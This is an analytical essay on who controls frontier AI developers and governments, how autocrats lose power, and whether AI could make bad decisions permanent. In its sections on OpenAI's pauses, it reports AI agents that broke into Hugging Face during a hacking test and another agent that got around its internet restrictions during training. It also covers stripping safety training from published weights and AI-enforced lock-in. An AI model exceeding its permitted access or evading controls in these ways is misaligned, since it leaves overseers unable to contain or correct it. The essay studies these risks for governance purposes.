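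An American company that openly defied its government would probably lose. But both disputes involved a company whose plans were public and whose models could not yet threaten the state. A government might react too late to a company head who hid what his systems could do. It might also hesitate to punish a supplier it could not replace. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained in March 2026 that the Pentagon had found itself "dependent on this one provider".

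Anthropic's refusal in this episode resembled the soldier's, because the company declined to let the state use its tool in ways it thought wrong. More troublingly, if the government can break such a refusal, it can also break one that protects the public from the government. The government power that makes a company head unlikely to take over therefore also makes it easier for a head of government to do so. This may be why nonplus regards an alliance between the two as one of the most likely routes to a takeover, since neither would then restrain the other.

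*Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay, argues that giving everyone their own AI probably wouldn't solve the problem. Even if ordinary people owned equal shares of the AI systems that ran the economy, an automated army would still have to take orders from someone. The essay also argues that defenders of freedom must stop every attempt to seize power, because a would-be dictator needs to succeed only once. This is true if a successful coup can't be reversed, but it leaves out deterrence. Plotters face prison or worse if they fail, and most people in a position to try have never tried.

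### Lawful orders and bad judgement

A few people's poor judgement could send a transition wrong even if nobody seized power or had bad intentions. A president could win office fairly, obey every court and still make a terrible decision, which an automated government would carry out before anyone had time to object.

Today, officials and soldiers can limit the harm from a lawful but mistaken order by asking for it in writing, pointing out problems, leaking plans to newspapers or working slowly. Schlesinger's reported instruction to Nixon's commanders was one such safeguard. But staff also obstruct good policies. For example, some of the Chinese officials who objected to Zero Trust were people it was catching. Replacing human staff with AI would remove resistance to both mistakes and good policies.

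Replacing officials with machines can still make serious mistakes much more likely. Suppose that one in ten of a leader's major orders is a serious error, and that officials block 60 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the good orders. Over 20 orders, the chance that at least one error gets through is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 per cent. If machines carry out every order, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The leader also gets one or two good orders carried out that officials would have blocked, but that benefit is not worth the added risk if any of the errors is permanent.

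Power could also become concentrated without anyone giving an order that looks wrong at the time. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that existing checks and balances will still work against huge and very fast AI workforces. 80,000 Hours gives a scenario in which elections continue and voters grow richer, so they accept whichever candidate offers them most, while a handful of people decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. The scenario is speculative, and it assumes that rich voters would care only about what candidates offer them, which is not how they behave now. But if it happened, the country's course would depend on whether that handful of people had good judgement.

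Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders is the best safeguard against an AI-enabled coup, but it would do little against this kind of error, because the systems would still carry out a foolish legal order, as most soldiers do. To prevent lawful mistakes, they would have to refuse unwise orders too, and they would then be doing part of the governing. *Against Against Handover* treats this as worth considering, arguing that a state exists to serve people and that AI might serve them better. That would protect the public from a ruler's bad judgement only if the AI system's judgement was sound, and the people who trained it would have decided for everyone whether it was.

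## Who decides about the most advanced AI, and who can overrule them

At the end of 2026, the best-known frontier AI developers are five American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their charters and share structures show who can dismiss the people in charge. Governments can overrule the companies, and the leaders of the United States and China each personally hold much of that power. But formal power can be hard to use. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive and had to take him back within five days.

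### Who can dismiss a chief executive

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him. A founder can keep control by holding shares with extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes this as common in technology companies and meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure. At Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, a founder's share carries ten votes and an ordinary share carries one. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction x of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else owns ordinary shares. He can win any vote if:

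10x > 1 − x

This is true whenever x is above 1/11, so he needs only about 9.1 per cent of the company to be impossible to outvote.

| Company | Who chooses most of the directors | How |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60 per cent of the votes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Ten-vote shares, which elect a majority of the board |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Slightly more than half of the votes between them |
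| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The right to appoint every director |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A special share that elects four of the seven directors |

The figure for Meta comes from Webull, a share-trading platform. Zuckerberg's control has made it hard for other shareholders to correct him. For years, Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Outside pressure eventually had an effect on Meta, but far too slowly to correct a mistake that does its damage within months.

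Musk is even harder to remove. xAI became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned investors that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes. He held 85.1 per cent of the votes before the company sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which investors complained that the sale would leave him with 79 per cent of the votes but only 42 per cent of the equity. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can dismiss him, and he controls those votes, so he cannot be dismissed without his consent. SpaceX went ahead with the sale in June.

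Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so its head, Demis Hassabis, has no separate shareholders or trustees to protect him. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Alphabet's executives can therefore overrule DeepMind whether it is wrong or right.

### Directors who do not answer to investors

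OpenAI and Anthropic gave people other than investors the power to choose directors, because they feared that investors would put profit ahead of safety. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call the people given this power "mission guardians". *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) summarises their argument that guardians can defeat their own purpose.

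Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a tiny sample. But the case illustrates how people who lose to a guardian have a reason to look for a way around him.

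At OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation can veto decisions about safety. Gioino reports that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that Altman chose the current board. The committee is likely to share the board's mistakes, which makes it a weaker check than an independent committee would be. Fried doubts that the directors will do anything rash soon. He worries more about their successors, because the arrangement has to work for decades.

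Anthropic divides control between its trustees and its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, but the trust elects most of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that share. Four of the seven can therefore decide any general shareholder vote. The seven own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the $83 offer price, which implies some 13 billion shares in total, so the founders have a majority of these votes with roughly 13 per cent of the company.

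Anthropic's seven founders are a better safeguard than one person would be, but they left OpenAI together and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings, so they may make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two founders' errors were 0.5, a figure made up for illustration, the seven would be equivalent to only 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent people.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would first have to appoint directors willing to do it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) adds that the trustees receive advance notice of certain important board decisions, which could give them time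 to object before the company acts.

The trust might be better at catching a conflict of interest than a misread safety test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience of testing dangerous products could be useful, but both men would depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical evidence.

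The trustees can also be overruled. In June 2026, Gioino reported that a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. Fried considers this an advantage, because trustees who know investors can remove them will not go too far. When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. On either account, the trustees are strongest against a mistake that only the chief executive favors, and much weaker if the people who can overrule them favor it too.

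Replacing the board could take longer after the founders leave. The Standard reports that once most of them have gone, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders would then need two annual elections to replace a majority of directors by elections alone. This would help against a hostile buyer, but it would equally delay shareholders with good reason to want new directors.

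### Trump and Xi

The American president can cancel a company's government contracts, restrict its exports and direct federal agencies to investigate it, all without holding any votes in the company. On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy.

The force can advise Trump but cannot overrule him, because it reports to him and his chief of staff. The administration does not present it as a regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Clayton has 120 days to assess the risks and recommend what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The other members include the head of the Federal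 Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Clayton is a lawyer with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He could still ask good questions, and as a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he knows how companies hide bad news. His instructions are a more serious limitation. He says Trump insisted on keeping the United States ahead, and he has argued that "the risk of not being first is high". An official told to stay ahead may be slow to recommend stopping. Trump also takes advice from Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers need.

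Congress can overrule a president by passing a law, though it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses if he vetoes it. Courts can block an illegal order. Both can correct mistakes as well as abuses, but judges usually let a lawful but foolish decision stand.

Xi Jinping faces fewer formal obstacles. He leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. By January 2026, the authorities had dismissed or begun to investigate five of the six officers who joined him on the party's top military commission in 2022. The party's Central Committee could in theory replace him, but its members have little opportunity to organise against him.

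Xi can also stop a company quickly. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a share sale by the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision himself. He has sometimes changed course under pressure. China abandoned most of its Covid controls in December 2022, within weeks of street protests, although a weak economy and the spread of the virus may have mattered more. In AI, he relies on private companies, engineers and local officials to carry out his plans, which limits what he can achieve but does not give them a formal say in his decisions.

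### How OpenAI's staff reversed its board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. No shareholder could overrule them, and Microsoft, the main investor, had almost no warning. Some of the directors' information came from a memo by Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist. He testified in 2025 that he had relied heavily on material from one executive, Mira Murati.

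Altman returned five days later. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff. Almost all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino, which would have left the directors with almost no staff. The directors most concerned about safety soon left the board.

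It is hard to say whether the staff corrected the directors' mistake about Altman or stopped the directors from correcting a real problem. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, but that doesn't prove it was wise to dismiss him so suddenly. The staff had mixed motives, since many held valuable shares in the company. They also had to judge the decision knowing little about the reasons for it, because the directors disclosed so few.

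The episode is good evidence that a company needs the consent of its skilled employees, even for a decision that belongs entirely to the board. It is weaker evidence that their consent makes decisions safer, because employees can protect a bad chief executive as effectively as a good one.

### A promise that Anthropic could change

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

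The earlier policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The directors could have refused the change, and the trustees could have objected or appointed different directors. Nobody outside the company had a vote. Unlike the dismissal of Altman, this change was to a published document, so outsiders could at least see what the company had given up.

Anthropic's reasoning was defensible. If one company pauses alone, a less careful rival may overtake it. But the new condition is hardest to meet in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest. If two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither has a lead, so neither pauses, even if both would prefer that both did.

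On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that neither business nor politics would change this. His promise is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus a few weeks earlier, in which Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei may have changed his mind, but the promise gives outsiders no power to hold him to it.

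Money could make the promise easier or harder to keep. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year. It could probably afford a delay of several months. But its total commitments were about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet these only if it keeps growing very quickly, so a long pause would be far more expensive than a short one.

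### The Pentagon's deadline

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defence department, moved even faster. On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to drop his conditions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Amodei refused. On Friday, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label that threatened the company's other business.

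Both sides knew what they disagreed about, so better information might not have changed the outcome. The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide on lawful military uses. This deserves some weight, because a company head who can limit what an army does also holds a great deal of unelected power. Amodei argued that some lawful uses were still dangerous or wrong. The speed of the decision is easier to criticise, because a three-day deadline left almost no time for Congress or anyone else to consider rules that might bind future governments and companies.

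Courts intervened within weeks but did not settle the matter. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel measure.

Amodei could decide what his own company would sell, but competition between suppliers meant he couldn't decide whether the Pentagon would get advanced AI. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Criticism from the public and from employees, who had no formal vote, then led OpenAI to revise the agreement to strengthen the limits on domestic surveillance.

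### OpenAI's decisions to stop

In 2026 OpenAI also stopped some of its own work. During a test of their hacking skills, some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible four days later, on 20 July, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

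OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Within five days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a category it defined broadly. Soon after, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

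These decisions are evidence that competition does not always force a company to continue. OpenAI gave up time and presumably revenue while its rivals kept working. It also seems to have responded more quickly in September than in July, which suggests it had learned something.

OpenAI's pauses are less reassuring as evidence of outside control, because the company itself chose when to stop, how much to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Outsiders can see the decisions it announced, but not any warnings that its leaders received and dismissed. If those leaders had misread the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, it is unclear who could have prevented the release.

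### Would outside checks catch an honest mistake?

An outside check has to discover a mistake and then get somebody to act on it. Let m be the chance that a company wrongly decides a system is safe, d the chance that outsiders detect the error, and h the chance that the company then listens or someone else makes it stop. The chance that the mistake goes ahead is:

m × (1 − d × h)

Suppose the chance of an error, m, is 10 per cent and outsiders detect 60 per cent of errors. If someone can force the company to stop, h, the share of warnings heeded, is 1, and the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 4 per cent. If the company can ignore warnings and listens half the time, the chance is 7 per cent. If an overconfident leader listens only one time in five, it is 8.8 per cent, only slightly lower than the 10 per cent with no check at all.

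A leader who is abusing his power won't listen to a warning he is free to ignore, so voluntary checks work better against honest mistakes than against malice. Among honest leaders, they protect least against those who are most sure of themselves.

**Embedded evaluators** are outside experts who work inside a company and examine its systems. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. They are probably the best of these checks for finding a technical error, because they can see evidence the public can't. Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise also suggested that inside access matters. But if evaluators rely on the company's own tests, they may repeat its mistakes. And unless they can publish their findings or tell a regulator, a chief executive can ignore their advice.

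**Audits**, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, compare what a company does with a written standard. They can catch a chief executive who secretly skips a promised test or an engineer who forgets it. They are much less useful if the standard itself is a mistake. An auditor comparing Anthropic's conduct with its new policy in February 2026 would not have faulted the company for dropping the pledge, because the new policy didn't include it.

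**The European Union** has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require safety measures and make a company withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. The company could easily pay that, so losing European customers would probably be a greater threat.

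The Commission can act whether a company was dishonest or merely wrong, but its powers are weaker before a product reaches Europe. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and withdrawing a product from the market would not have prevented that. The Commission may also struggle to recognise an error that the developer's own specialists missed.

**The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 calls for companies to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump and six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Khaleej Times describes it as a commitment to self-police, which Trump called "morally binding". The auditor might help a conscientious company find a mistake, but the accord has no legal force, so a reckless company can break it and lose only some goodwill.

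All four are checks on companies, and none lets an evaluator or auditor stop a president from making a lawful but disastrous decision about AI.

### How few people really decide?

Zuckerberg and Musk each control a company alone, Page and Brin control one together, and Anthropic has seven founders and five trustees. If OpenAI's Foundation has eight to ten directors, about 25 people hold the formal power to choose the leaders of all five developers. Nonplus used almost the same number to define extreme concentration of power, but these 25 people are very far from controlling humanity's future, because they compete with one another and depend on governments, customers and thousands of employees.

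The companies also depend on one another. Axios reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, which gives Musk some influence over a competitor. Google builds rival models but owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. These links make it harder for one company to act without regard to the others. They also make the companies less independent than they appear, because a supplier or investor could put similar pressure on several of them at once.

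The people who can make a decision are often not the people who can change the outcome. OpenAI's directors made a decision that their staff reversed. Amodei refused a contract, and another supplier accepted one within hours. But Anthropic's directors approved a new safety policy that changed what the company had promised to do, and employees and investors did not reverse it. Control over decisions inside one company seems quite concentrated, while control over the industry's general direction is much less so.

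People often push back too late. OpenAI's staff needed five days to restore Altman, a court needed about a month to block the label on Anthropic, and Meta's critics waited years. These delays are tolerable when a wrong decision leads to lost money or a lost job, but they are much more dangerous if an AI system can copy itself or attack other computers before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

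Outsiders are most likely to hear about such a mistake early from employees, who see what happens inside the company. Employees have also pressed their employers in public, including through the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. A letter puts less pressure on a company than 700 resignations would, but it lets employees object without destroying the organisation they want to improve. Their shares may discourage them from going further, because people whose savings depend on a future share price have a reason to hope that a safety problem is minor. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's ordinary employees could sell only up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and that most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

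Employees' threats to resign will also carry less weight if AI takes over more of their work. Formal voting rights might last longer. Anthropic's employees receive special shares that let them vote on a few matters, and those votes would still count if the company no longer needed their labour. But the shares don't let them vote on whether to train or release a model, and a company that replaced most of its staff would have very few employees left to vote.

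## Whether a bad decision can be undone

OpenAI's staff reversed their directors' decision in five days, but people living under a dictator have often had to wait for him to die. Bad rule has also ended when a successor changed policy, when insiders or protesters removed the ruler, when he lost a war, and when rival countries did so much better that his policies became hard to defend.

### How autocrats leave office

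In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs. Among those who ruled for at least 20 years, 31 per cent died in office, protests drove out 24 per cent and coups removed 10 per cent. Those who had also reached age 65 ruled for a median of 30 years.

Most autocrats never manage to get rid of the people who could replace them. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* reports that the 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for autocrats who left in other ways. Coups end many of the shorter careers. They account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits by national leaders between 1945 and 2015, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. A dictator's mistakes are therefore more likely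 to cost him his job early on, while he still has potential replacements.

His departure doesn't usually bring democracy, especially if he has ruled for a long time and concentrated power in his own hands.

| Rulers in power for at least 20 years | Died in office | Democracy within a year of their exit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 24% |
| Personal dictators | 40% | 20% |
| Personal dictators aged 65 or over | 50% | 8% |

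When autocrats left after less than 20 years, democracy followed 48 per cent of the time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that long-serving rulers weaken the institutions and sideline the competent officials that a democracy would need. The 8 per cent figure is probably based on only a few countries, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact number.

Of the ways a dictator can leave power, natural death changes the least. Good Authority reports that the same regime was still in power a year later in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit. After five years, the figures were 76 and 32 per cent. The people around a dying ruler have mostly chosen to support him and have privileges to protect, so they tend to unite behind a successor. Even when a regime falls, the next one may be no freer. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) find that about half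 of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

But figures on regimes are only a rough guide to what happens to a particular decision. A regime can survive while its worst policies end. The Communist Party still ruled China after Mao died in 1976, but within a few years Deng Xiaoping had begun to dismantle collective farming. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also find that repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving ruler leaves, though this may partly be a return to normal, since repression usually rises near the end of such a ruler's time in office. A bad policy can also outlive the ruler, as it did when Lysenko remained influential for 11 years after Stalin's death.

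Defeat and competition come from outside, so they can reverse a bad decision even when nobody inside the country is able to. In 1979 Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin and Vietnam's overthrew Pol Pot. Competition can take much longer. Japan's shoguns severely restricted foreign trade and travel from the 1630s, and no foreign power made them reconsider for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Japan agreed to open two ports the next year.

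### When assassins hit and when they miss

Rulers often fall when their countries are already changing, so to isolate the effect of losing a leader, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compares leaders killed by assassins with leaders who survived an attack. Survival can depend on chance, as in 1976, when a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders instead.

Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives for attempts on national leaders' lives since 1875 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the assassin actually fired the gun or set off the bomb. They allowed for the type of weapon, because guns killed the leader about 30 per cent of the time and bombs only 7 per cent. They also compared the countries on eight measures from before the attack, including war, democracy and the leader's age. Only population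 differed clearly between the two groups, and one difference in eight could easily be chance. The effect of an assassination is then:

effect = average change after a killing − average change after a failed attempt

Countries whose autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies by the following year than countries whose autocrat survived. The gap in democracy was 19 points after ten years but had shrunk considerably by 20 years. Over those 20 years, the share of lawful leadership changes was 19 points higher in the countries whose autocrat died. The death of a democratic leader made no difference to institutions.

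Olken explains in *Leaders and Democratic Institutions* that the comparison could mislead if attackers generally tried hardest when a regime was about to fall anyway, because successful attacks would then appear to cause changes that were already coming. The United States, for example, tried to kill Saddam Hussein on the eve of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The similarity between the two groups of countries makes this problem less likely but can't rule it out.

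The 13-point difference could also come partly from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives an attack may crack down on his opponents. A more speculative part of the study suggests that the killings account for most of the difference, while failed attempts slightly reduce the chance of democracy. About three-quarters of attempts fail, so the two effects largely cancel out, and the average attempt does little to make democracy more likely. Successful attacks also seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way.

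Jones and Olken found much smaller changes after natural deaths than after assassinations, and only among extreme autocrats. Perhaps a long illness gives insiders time to agree on a successor. Countries where people try to assassinate the ruler may also be readier for change. The study is good evidence that one autocrat's survival can keep a country's institutions from changing, but a dictator's natural death can't be relied on to create the same opportunity for change.

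### How AI could make a regime permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove the usual reasons regimes end. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. They define lock-in as a large drop in the number of ways a feature of society is likely to turn out in the long run. Under this definition, a law can be locked in even if rulers could repeal it, as long as they almost certainly never will.

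The argument has three steps. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, restates and extends it.

The goals of human institutions change because people die and their successors want different things. An AI system's goals could be preserved, because computers can copy the system exactly and repair damaged copies. Suppose a government stores copies at ten sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in a year, and replaces any losses at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. A war could destroy them together, so the real risk would be much higher, but good storage could still preserve the data for a very long time.

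This step assumes that the data are enough to determine what the goal requires in situations nobody foresaw. The text of a constitution isn't enough, which is why courts argue about what the framers meant. MacAskill suggests reloading the original AI and asking it, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison. That works only if the developers gave the AI the intended goal and it can apply that goal sensibly to a world very different from the one it learned about.

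AI systems would handle enforcement. They would run the police and the army, and stop anyone from building systems loyal to somebody else. Officials could check each new version against the stored original. This works only if the machines remain reliable for centuries and nobody finds a way to trick or alter them. Copying the systems adds a risk, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them.

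A ruler with poor judgement could easily give the system a badly chosen instruction. If he also gives it enough power to resist changes, it could keep enforcing something that even he never wanted.

For a bad decision to be permanent, the regime behind it would need to have no outside rival able to overturn it. That could happen if one government controlled the world, if several signed a treaty that AI systems enforced, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. One of these conditions would have to survive every later disaster and invention. Japan's shoguns faced no irresistible outside pressure for two centuries, until foreign steamships arrived. MacAskill answers that invention may eventually slow or stop, because there may be only so much to discover. But the regime would first have to survive all the inventions made before then.

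### Turning ten years into forever

A ruler could start with temporary control and keep extending it. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years. It uses that time to develop ways of holding power for another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

For this to work, the risk of losing power has to fall fast enough. If p₁ is the chance of losing power in the first period, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on, then:

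P(never losing power) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Suppose a regime's risk of losing power is 20 per cent in the first ten years, 10 per cent in the next 20, 5 per cent in the next 40, and keeps halving as the periods double in length. Its chance of never losing power is then about 65 per cent. If the risk is instead 20 per cent in each of these periods, the regime eventually falls, but it has an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years. If the risk is 20 per cent every decade, it has an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century.

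Dictators face less risk of a coup the longer they rule, but old age eventually stops them. MacAskill thinks advanced medicine or digital copies of minds could remove that limit, and he imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Those copies would presumably have shared his belief in Lysenko's theories, so nobody in the government would have been likely to correct it.

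MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

### How strong is the case for lock-in?

Sceptics argue that because society has always changed, the effects of present decisions should fade. The effect of assassinations shrinks after 20 years, which fits this view. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that society has a stable state to settle into. His better reply is that earlier rulers were mortal and depended on human enforcers, so their failures are weak evidence about a ruler with neither limitation.

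The objection that all three steps have to succeed together is harder to answer. Nobody has built an AI system that anyone could trust to police a country for ten years, let alone a million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a good case that lock-in is possible, but MacAskill's claim that lasting effects are fairly likely this century also depends on developers building the technology soon and rulers using it for lock-in.

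Some rulers might not want to undo a bad decision. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could reconsider his values or give up power, but he thinks most people who hold power will find a reason to keep it a little longer. Even someone with good intentions might think it reckless to give up power if fascists could win it later. Poor judgement could do the most lasting harm here, because a well-meaning leader who is certain of his values could remove everyone else's ability to discover that he was wrong. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses partly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, a society that designs its successors to share its opinions would lose one of its main ways of correcting those opinions.

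### Is there enough time to correct a mistake?

Many mistakes become irreversible without anybody locking in a regime. People can correct a mistake only if:

time to notice it + time to act < time until it becomes irreversible

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. OpenAI could start withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o after three days because every user depended on its servers. Withdrawal stops further use, but people still have the answers they have already received. If someone can get instructions for a weapon from a model in two days, a company that takes three days to notice the danger and shut the model down will be too late to keep the instructions from them.

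Users can also resist the withdrawal of a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. Similar complaints could delay a withdrawal made for safety reasons, particularly if hospitals or government offices relied on the model.

The second example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted a link to them on a public forum. Meta had no way to recall the copies. A developer has to notice a mistake and act before the first stranger finishes downloading the model, which might take ten minutes, so nearly all the checking has to happen before publication.

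Safety training doesn't solve this problem, because people who have the weights can remove the training. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training in Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but it doesn't necessarily cause irreversible harm. Outside researchers can examine published weights, which may help them notice faults sooner. Suppose a published model can find security holes in common software, and attackers need 30 days to exploit one. The software's makers can prevent the damage if they need 20 days to find and repair the hole, but not if they need 40. Withholding the weights may only delay the threat, since open models tend to catch up within months, but in the 40-day case the makers need only ten more days.

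### What happens when progress speeds up

Faster AI progress would shorten both of the periods being compared, but probably not equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Covid vaccines. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, a period that faster laboratories would not have shortened.

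Suppose that correcting a mistake takes h months of human decisions and m months of technical work, and that it becomes irreversible after r months. If technical work and the harmful process both become s times as fast while human decisions do not, people can correct the mistake only if:

h + m/s < r/s, or equivalently s < (r − m)/h

If correcting a mistake takes two months of human decisions and four months of technical work at today's speed, and the mistake becomes irreversible after 24 months, people have 18 months to spare. Faster progress shortens both the technical work and the time until the mistake becomes irreversible, but the human decisions still take two months. People can therefore correct the mistake only if progress is less than ten times as fast as today. At 12 times today's speed, they would need about 2.3 months and have only two.

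In this example, halving the time for human decisions raises the limit from 10 times today's speed to 20 times, while eliminating the technical work entirely raises it only to 12 times. A company or government that expects rapid progress should therefore decide in advance who can order a shutdown and what evidence would justify one.

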